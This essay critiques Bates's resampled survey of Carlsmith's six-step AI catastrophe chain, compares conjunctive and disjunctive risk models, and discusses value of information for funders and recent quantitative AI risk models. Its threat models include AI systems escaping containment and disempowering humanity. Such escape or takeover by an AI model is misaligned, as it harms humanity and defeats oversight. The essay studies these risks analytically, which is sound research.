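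Bates did some of this. He committed to the full survey as his main result before seeing the outcome and planned the experts-only run as a check, but he added the trimmed run only after a reader asked for it. If he had planned and published all three together, the headline could not have been that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Only about half of the estimates fell below 3% even in the most favourable run, and 35% to 40% did in the experts-only run.

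## Testing the chain of premises itself

However an analyst weights the forecasters, their answers still go into the same six steps. Several of Bates's commenters thought such a long list of requirements already biases estimates downwards, and one added that resampling makes the bias worse. A careful person working alone can watch for the problem, but a survey will include people who don't, and resampling carries their low answers into many of the combined estimates.

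### Random numbers in the chain

Another commenter filled the chain with numbers that contain no information about AI. A computer drew six numbers at random between 10% and 90%, multiplied them, and repeated this thousands of times. Each number averages 50%, so the products average 50% to the sixth power, or about 1.6%. Roughly 86% of the products fall below 3%.

Bates's headline figure was also 1.6%, but that is a coincidence, because his was a geometric mean of odds and the 1.6% for the random products is an arithmetic mean. The random products have a geometric mean of odds of about 0.7%, compared with Bates's 1.6%, and their arithmetic mean of 1.6% compares with 9.65% in the survey. So the respondents' answers raised the result well above what the structure produces by itself.

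The demonstration is still a useful baseline for anyone designing a chain. With four steps the random products average 6.25%, and with ten they average 0.1%. The number of steps depends partly on how finely the author divides the story. Splitting a 50% step in two shouldn't change the estimated risk, so people would need to answer about 71% to each half. Someone who feels unsure about both may instead write 50% twice, which would halve the estimate.

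### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

In a conjunctive model, catastrophe happens only if every item on a list comes true. In a disjunctive model, any one of them is enough. With three items, the two formulas are

all needed: p₁ × p₂ × p₃

any one enough: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃),

where each probability in the second formula assumes that the earlier items have not happened.

Suppose three forecasters answer 10%, 50% and 90% to every question. Resampling gives 27 equally likely combinations under either formula.

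| | All three needed | Any one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Median risk | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| Share of estimates below 10% | 70% | 0% |
| Share of estimates above 90% | 0% | 70% |

The answers are the same in both columns. Bates's argument that disagreement favours low-risk worlds therefore depends on the first formula being roughly right for AI.

Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, thinks Carlsmith's chain of premises is badly wrong. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res 2022), he lists about fifteen things that must go right for humanity to survive. For example, researchers must foresee every lethal problem in time, and the leading organisation must be able to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones. He puts the chance of ruin above 90%.

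Soares's list has the opposite bias. Fifteen requirements at 80% each multiply to a 3.5% chance of survival, even though 80% sounds optimistic. Soares accepts that the items are correlated, since a civilisation competent enough to solve one would probably solve others, and that this makes the chance of survival higher than the product. One reader also objected that he never states a premise his argument needs, that an early misaligned AI would succeed in defeating humanity.

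### The case against Carlsmith's steps

One of Bates's commenters asked which of Carlsmith's six premises a catastrophe requires. In the commenter's view, the first is necessary because there is no AGI risk without AGI. The second, strong incentives, is unnecessary because curiosity could be enough, as Carlsmith had accepted. The third is also unnecessary because somebody would try an unsafe design even if safe ones were easy. The commenter counted the fourth and fifth premises as a single requirement and kept the sixth, which leaves three requirements.

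Whether Carlsmith's allowance of a percentage point or two for such routes is enough depends on a quantity his chain leaves out:

P(catastrophe) = P(premise true) × P(catastrophe if true) + P(premise false) × P(catastrophe if false).

Multiplying the premises together assumes that a catastrophe cannot happen if any premise is false. Carlsmith's first two premises have a joint probability of 52%, and he gives a 60% chance that premise 3, that safe systems are much harder to build, is then false. If premise 3 is true, his last three premises have a joint probability of 24.7%. If that probability is a quarter as large when premise 3 is false, counting this case adds 1.9 percentage points and raises the total from 5.1% to about 7%. A survey could ask, after each premise, how likely a catastrophe would be if that premise turned out false.

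Omitted routes can matter much more for the low-risk share. Suppose Bates's chain misses a separate route that carries a 3% risk in every world. The mean rises from 9.65% to about 12.4%, but the low-risk share at 3% drops from about half to zero. The drop would be smaller if the extra risk were itself uncertain, with some worlds having almost none of it. (The complaint about extra routes to life in the Drake equation has the same form.)

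The other main criticism, which Carlsmith had anticipated, is that people don't fully imagine the earlier premises coming true when they estimate the later ones. If the right probability for each of the last three premises is 80%, and someone says 60% because they are still picturing today's world, the product of their three estimates is 42% of what it should be. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. The usual example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. If Trump had survived four of them, he would have been a much stronger candidate than he was when Silver made the forecast.

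One surprising result can't show that 2% was wrong, and the multiplication rule is correct. There is also little evidence that the method generally gives low answers, though Bates's survey provides some weak evidence. Respondents' direct estimates averaged 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% average for the products of their own answers. This comparison assumes that the 23.2% is a geometric mean of odds, like the other averages he reported with it. The question about deliberate misuse may explain part of the gap.

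### Bates's replies and the shortened chain

Bates answered that critics who preferred a disjunctive model should publish one with numbers. Soares, for example, had attached no probabilities to his list. One critic agreed that Carlsmith's was the only quantified model available, and suggested that the scenarios overlap too much to separate easily. Bates had hoped that the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project would supply a quantified disjunctive model, but the numerical results its team later published also used Carlsmith's chain.

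He also disliked the vocabulary. In his own field, a model multiplies probabilities when an outcome requires several things to happen and adds them when the outcome can happen in alternative ways, and nobody classifies the whole model as one kind or the other. He agreed that structural uncertainty would raise the total risk of something going badly wrong with AI. He was less sure that it would raise the narrower risk the Future Fund had asked about, because the extra routes to a bad outcome might involve deliberate misuse instead of loss of control.

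He replied numerically, by shortening the chain from six steps to four. He merged humanity's loss of power with whether that loss is an existential catastrophe, and merged deployment with access to dangerous inputs. The low-risk share fell somewhat, and the most extreme products, around one in a million, disappeared. The geometric mean of odds hardly changed.

Merging steps doesn't answer the critics, who wanted some steps removed. It multiplies each person's answers to two questions together, so all six questions still lower the result. With the random numbers, merging two pairs of steps leaves the mean at 1.6%, while deleting two steps quadruples it to 6.25% and cuts the share of results below 3% from 86% to about 41%. The merged chain is better evidence on correlation, because it keeps some of each person's answers together.

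### A race between alignment and catastrophe

Bates took up structural uncertainty himself in a second essay, which he entered in Open Philanthropy's contest. Carlsmith's chain asks whether every step towards catastrophe happens, but not whether something else happens first. If people solve alignment in 2050, a catastrophe due in 2055 never arrives. Bates turned the chain into a race:

1. Each step towards an AI catastrophe has a fixed probability, equal to the survey's mean answer, and takes some time.
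2. Alignment arrives on a date of its own and reduces the risk of losing control of AI to zero from then on.
3. Other disasters, such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government, can also come first. Their rates come from published estimates.
4. On each run, the computer draws the timings at random from the survey's answers and records the winner.

The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. The 9.8% is close to the ordinary mean from the first essay, so the reduction doesn't come from using the geometric mean of odds. It doesn't come from resampling the probabilities either, because Bates held them fixed.

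Using only median dates would have hidden the effect. The median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and alignment in 2060, so catastrophe would always come first. But about 20% of respondents expected alignment to be solved before a catastrophe. Moving the invention date from 2024 to 2070 also roughly halved the risk, because it left more time to solve alignment.

Part of the reduction came from probability moving to other disasters, so it is less comforting than it sounds. Bates also lists assumptions he thinks an expert could improve. He treats alignment as a single event that works perfectly and depends on time passing, although money or expertise might be the real constraint. He also assumes that governments don't respond to danger by speeding up research.

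I see two more problems. Someone who expects an early solution to alignment may already have given lower probabilities for the steps in the chain, in which case the race counts their optimism twice. Drawing the dates separately can also pair one person's late catastrophe with another's early alignment, the same problem that affected the premises. Running the race with each respondent's own dates would show how much this matters.

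The race also adds only ways for an AI catastrophe not to happen. Bates's first essay mentions a structural assumption that works in the other direction, which is that there is only ever one AGI. If ten systems each carried an independent 5% risk, the total risk would be about 40%. It would stay near 5% if a single unknown, such as whether a common alignment method works, determined the outcome for all ten.

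### Newer models with numbers

Since 2022, a few authors have published the kind of model Bates asked for. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) start from four ways humanity could survive: science hits a barrier, the world bans dangerous research, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would. Doom requires all four to fail. They argue that ruling out a significant risk takes unreasonable confidence in these possibilities.

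This reverses Carlsmith's framing, but the calculation still multiplies four conditional probabilities. If each story has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones failed, the risk is 6.25%, and at 90% it rises to 66%. The change of framing may matter more than the formula, because a person who hesitates to give any story of destruction more than 50% may also hesitate to give any story of survival that much. One critic points out that the list may omit possible ways to survive, such as rival AI systems keeping each other in check, which would make the estimate too high.

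In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, Grossi (2025) argues that someone with no view either way should reach a higher figure than the model first suggests, because of how the layers relate to each other. Indifference gives different probabilities of doom depending on where one applies it. A 50% chance at each of the four layers gives 6.25%, but equal chances for the five possible endings, four of survival and one of doom, give 20%.

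Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, have two routes to catastrophe. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. It is then either misaligned from the start, with probability p₃, or aligned at first but impossible to correct when its goals later go wrong, with probability p₄:

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The first two steps are both necessary, but either of the last two problems is enough. Setting all four inputs to 50% gives about 19%, three times the figure for a plain four-step chain. Running the earlier random numbers through each structure shows how much a model's form affects the result, since those numbers don't reflect anyone's opinion about AI.

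| Structure | Mean of random inputs | Share below 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps, all needed | 1.6% | about 86% |
| Four steps, all needed | 6.25% | about 41% |
| Growiec and Prettner's two routes | 18.75% | about 5% |
| Six routes, any one enough | 98.4% | 0% |

Bates predicted that his skew would remain in a model that mixes necessary steps with alternatives. It does, but the low-risk share becomes much smaller.

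This work does not yet give analysts a second set of answers to resample. Growiec and Prettner chose inputs that reproduce the overall estimates of well-known people, and they know of no survey that has asked experts for the four probabilities. Other recent work is further from Carlsmith's question. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) samples from Bayesian networks, which can represent several causes of the same event, but it covers cyberattacks rather than loss of control. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reject using a single product of probabilities for all AI risk and treat each pathway separately, but they do not estimate probabilities. One of their pathways is a gradual handover of authority that permanently disempowers humanity without an acute disaster, which could happen without the trillion dollars' worth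 of damage that Carlsmith requires.

### Averaging over models

One critic suggested collecting several models, asking people how good each one is, running Bates's analysis on all of them and taking a weighted average of the results. The critic was unenthusiastic even about this, but thought the models' opposite biases would partly cancel.

As a rough illustration, we can combine Bates's survey, which has a mean of 9.65% and a low-risk share of about half, with a disjunctive model that always gives 90%.

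| Weight on the disjunctive model | Mean risk | Low-risk share at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.65% | 50% |
| 10% | 17.7% | 45% |
| 30% | 33.8% | 35% |
| 50% | 49.8% | 25% |

A weight of 10% nearly doubles the mean but barely changes the low-risk share. Averaging therefore does little to resolve the disagreement about the mean unless people can agree on the weights, and the biases may not be equally large. The models must also describe the same event. For example, Soares's 90% estimate is for ruin within our lifetimes, while Bates's survey assumes AGI and sets no deadline.

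A new survey could measure the bias directly by asking the same people to assign probabilities to a list of steps to catastrophe and a list of things that must go right to avoid it. Multiplying the probabilities in each list gives a chance of catastrophe and a chance of avoiding it, which add up to 100% if the person is consistent. Someone whose answers give 5% and 10% has left 85% unaccounted for, and should revisit both lists before anyone resamples either of them.

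## Using a distribution of risk in decisions

Even if everyone accepted a chain and a set of weights, a funder would still have to turn the distribution into a decision. Many decisions depend only on its mean. Examples are the value of a single bet on a catastrophe and the value of a safety programme with a fixed cost that removes a tenth of the risk, however large the risk is. At Bates's mean of 9.65%, the programme removes just under one percentage point on average. The reduction is almost zero in the low-risk half of his synthetic estimates and five points or more in about the top 5%, but the average is the same as if the risk were known to be 9.65%.

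The mean is no longer enough if the programme works better in some worlds than in others. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The programme removes a fifth of it in the first case but only a twentieth in the second, because methods that work on an easy problem tend to fail on a hard one. On average it removes

½ × 0.2 × 1% + ½ × 0.05 × 19% = 0.575 percentage points.

Multiplying the average risk of 10% by the average reduction of 12.5% would give 1.25 percentage points, more than twice as much. The spread also matters if people can find out which world they are in before they act, and would act differently as a result.

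### What it is worth to know who wired the house

In Bates's house example, the annual fire risk is 50% if the electrician Smith did the wiring and about 1% otherwise. For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18.4% of the houses.

Bates attached no costs to the example. Suppose the buyer has no insurance, a fire would cost £200,000, and rewiring costs £15,000 and brings any house down to a 1% risk. The expected costs over the first year are:

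| | Leave the wiring alone | Rewire |
|---|---|---|
| Smith wired the house | £100,000 | £17,000 |
| Someone else did | £2,000 | £17,000 |
| The buyer doesn't know | £20,000 | £17,000 |

A buyer who can't find out should rewire, at an expected cost of £17,000. A buyer who can find out will rewire only if Smith did the work, which brings the expected cost down to about £4,800. The difference of about £12,200 is the value of information, the most that the buyer should pay to learn who the electrician was. For actions *a* and possible worlds *w*, the general formula is

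value of information = minₐ E[cost(a, w)] − E[minₐ cost(a, w)].

In the first term, the buyer must choose a single action for all worlds. In the second, the buyer learns which world is the actual one and then picks the cheapest action for it.

The information is worth less if it is unreliable or slow. An inspection that is wrong one time in ten is worth about £9,500. A perfectly accurate inspection that takes six months is worth only about £3,200, because the chance that Smith did the wiring adds about £9,000 of expected fire damage during the wait.

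Finding out whether Smith wired the house is also worth nothing if the answer wouldn't change the buyer's decision. A £50 fire blanket that reduces fire damage by a tenth saves £200 a year in an ordinary house and £10,000 a year in one that Smith wired, so the buyer should get one either way.

The occupants learn something about the risk just by living in the house. After a year without a fire, the probability that Smith did the wiring falls from 18% to 10%, and the risk for the next year falls from 10% to 6%. A fire during that first year would instead raise the next year's risk to 46%. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe this way, so evidence about AI has to come from less severe events.

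### Three ways to divide a 10% risk

The risk in the house example divides naturally into two cases, because one person either did the wiring or didn't, but a 10% risk from AI has no such natural division. In Rheingans-Yoo's urn example, the first draw picks the urn that the ball will come from. The overall chance of a dangerous ball is always 10%, but the value of prevention depends on how that risk is divided among the urns.

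The table compares two imaginary measures. One halves the odds of drawing a dangerous ball from either urn, and the other halves the chance of getting the worse urn. The last column gives the value of learning which urn it is before deciding whether to buy the first measure, if that measure's cost is equivalent to three percentage points of risk. All results are in percentage points.

| Possible risks after the first draw | Risk removed by halving the odds | Risk removed by halving the chance of the worse urn | Value of learning the urn |
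|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 9.9%, 50% chance of 10.1% | 4.7 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 50% chance of 1%, 50% chance of 19% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| 90% chance of 0.1%, 10% chance of 99.1% | 0.1 | 4.95 | 0 |

Halving the odds is nearly useless in the bottom row because it only lowers the risk from 99.1% to 98.2%. A wider spread also doesn't always make information more valuable. Learning the urn only helps in the middle row, where the buyer can save the money if the risk turns out to be 1%. It wouldn't change the decision in the other rows, because the measure is worth buying for both urns in the top row and for neither in the bottom row.

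Rheingans-Yoo's rule is to divide the risk according to things the intervention can't change, work out the intervention's effect in each case, and then average the effects. A division is also useful if it is based on something people can discover before they have to choose.

### Whether a split made from survey answers is useful

Rheingans-Yoo used an exaggerated case to show why a split made from survey answers is hard to interpret. In this case, a quarter of experts think aligned systems are almost certainly not much harder to build than misaligned ones, and the other three-quarters are almost certain that they are.

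Survey answers split between low and high risk could mean that alignment has a fixed difficulty that nobody knows. Work on alignment might then achieve little, because it is either unnecessary or hopeless. But the same answers could come from experts who disagree about who will build AGI. If only well-funded developers can build it, they will add an alignment team and solve the problem easily, whereas if anybody can build it, many developers won't have one. A funder could then do a lot of good by influencing who gets access. A large share of low-risk answers therefore doesn't show that prevention has little value.

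A new survey could create a useful split by naming a possible finding and asking for risk estimates under each result. Suppose a respondent puts the risk at 10% and gives a planned test of containment methods a 60% chance of success. Success would lower their estimate to 4% and failure would raise it to 19%, for a weighted average of 10%. The funder should then buy the odds-halving measure from the table only if the test fails, because at 4% the measure removes just two points of risk for a price equivalent to three. The test is therefore worth about 0.6 percentage points of risk, which the funder can compare with the cost of running it.

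### Bates's advice to funders

Bates advised funders to spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and to prepare a plan for each case. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to avoid losing control of it. In a low-risk world, they might treat AI as he said they treat natural pandemics, relying mostly on the honour system until an outbreak and then committing massive resources. He thought knowing which world we are in could save trillions of dollars on unnecessary protective infrastructure.

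Yet he also expected most measures that were cost-effective before his analysis to remain so afterwards. He argued that while so many cheap and useful measures lack funding, it hardly matters whether the risk is 1% or 10%. The two claims are compatible, because the cheap measures are like the fire blanket and giving up the benefits of AGI is like rewiring the house. This suggests that the information is worth most to governments deciding whether to restrict AI, and less to a charitable fund choosing among research grants. Rheingans-Yoo added that the Future Fund already reasoned over distributions a good deal in its unpublished cost-benefit estimates.

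Preparing two plans only helps if someone can tell in time which one to use. Otherwise the funder has to choose the single action that does best on average. The low-risk plan also relies on an early, survivable warning. Carlsmith's chain allows for such a warning, because AI systems cause more than a trillion dollars of damage before humanity loses control. If humanity loses control too soon after that damage for anyone to respond, the plan fails in the cases where people wrongly judged the risk to be low.

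To decide what to study first, Bates compared the synthetic estimates below 3% with those above 35%, one question at a time. Both groups gave much the same answers about incentives. They differed most on whether anyone would deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task and whether its power would grow until humanity lost control. He set the first question aside because an AI would still kill most people in that scenario, though on human orders. That left the second question, containment. He wrote that if humanity could contain such an AI with at least about 60% probability, we very likely live in a safe world.

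That conclusion is too strong. Bates's comparison leaves out the estimates between 3% and 35%, which make up more than 40% of the total. With the other five answers at their survey averages, a 60% chance of containment still leaves a risk of about 13%, and the chance of containment must reach about 91% to bring the risk below 3%. Some of the separation between the groups also comes from arithmetic, since an answer below 35% to any question keeps an estimate out of the high-risk group.

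How well a question separates the groups depends largely on how much respondents disagree about it. If the analyst draws the answers independently, then

Var(ln R) = Σⱼ Var(ln pⱼ),

where R is the synthetic estimate and pⱼ is the answer drawn for question j. Each question's share of the spread is its own variance divided by the total. Containment stands out because the answers to it varied so widely.

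Wide disagreement is a reason to research a question, but the value of that research also depends on whether it can settle the question in time and whether the answer would change a plan. One advantage of studying containment is that researchers can test methods on existing systems before relying on them with more dangerous ones. Progress may still be slow, since the 2023 project with concerned and sceptical forecasters found no short-term question likely to settle much of their disagreement by 2030. Containment also isn't fixed, because funders can improve it as well as measure it.

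### Quantitative AI risk models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models apply similar methods to narrower risks and collect more information from each expert. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by the research group SaferAI and co-authors, contains nine models of AI-assisted attacks. Each calculates an expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

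For one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small companies, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine. The experts gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then estimated again. A typical question was how likely a step would be to succeed if the attackers' AI could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. There were ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had about 50 questions to answer. For each, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

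The analysts fitted curves to each expert's answers. For each simulation run, they picked one expert at random and drew all the factors from that person's curves. Unlike Bates's method, this includes each expert's own uncertainty and avoids mixing different experts' answers in the same run. It still gives every expert equal weight, and it assumes that one of them is right about the whole model.

The experts differed in how well their ranges reflected disagreement. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average might be expected to give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently because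 the expert had overlooked the baseline.

The resulting distribution of losses was so skewed that at least three-quarters of the draws were below the mean. Bates's survey has the same kind of skew, but a company or regulator that has to budget for average losses still needs the mean. No single factor dominated the uncertainty in these models, so there is no obvious one to study first, as there was with containment.

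Language models simulating five cybersecurity specialists supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. On the ransomware model, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated specialists also disagreed less with one another than the human experts did, perhaps only because they were too similar. The team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers yet.

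The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), proposes using such models to direct research. Analysts can look for the factor whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the risk, or for the disagreement between experts that most affects the total. An earlier study in the series, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), gives the example of a step where attackers rarely succeed without AI. AI help with that step could matter far more than help with a step they already find easy.

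The team also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad inputs. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging for cybersecurity, where reviewers can draw on past attacks, but reviewers of the later steps in Carlsmith's chain have no comparable record.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean directly, proposing expected harm as the common basis for deciding when an AI system's potential for misuse requires stronger safeguards. Its cyber model multiplies the conditional probabilities of an attack's phases and ignores correlation between them. The authors chose illustrative values for the model, so it includes no disagreement among forecasters. They found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons.

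A regulator may want to guard against underestimating a harm's probability. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that someone estimating the probability can do this by using an upper quantile, or can use a lower one to avoid unnecessary regulation. The choice of quantile can affect the result more than anything else in the analysis. In Bates's survey, for example, the lower quartile is below 1% and the 95th percentile is about 50%.

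Most current models treat their inputs as independent, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call this assumption "rarely justified" in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Modelling these links takes much more work as inputs are added, since five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the proper use and limits of expert estimates for frontier AI also remain underexplored.

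Jackson and colleagues draw on a workshop with 22 specialists to argue that different decisions need different kinds of evidence. Most models cover only some of the ways that harm could occur, so their totals may be closer to lower bounds. This is a serious problem for someone who needs an upper bound to certify that a system is safe. It is less serious for someone choosing between safeguards, because two models can disagree about the total damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order.

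Carlsmith's chain multiplies the probabilities of its premises, so reducing any one of them by a fifth reduces the overall risk by a fifth, whatever the others are. If one safeguard reduces the chance that containment fails by a fifth, and another at the same price reduces the chance that alignment is hard by a tenth, the first is better whether the overall risk is 1% or 30%. Forecasters who agree about those two reductions can therefore agree on which safeguard to fund first, even if they disagree widely about how much to spend.
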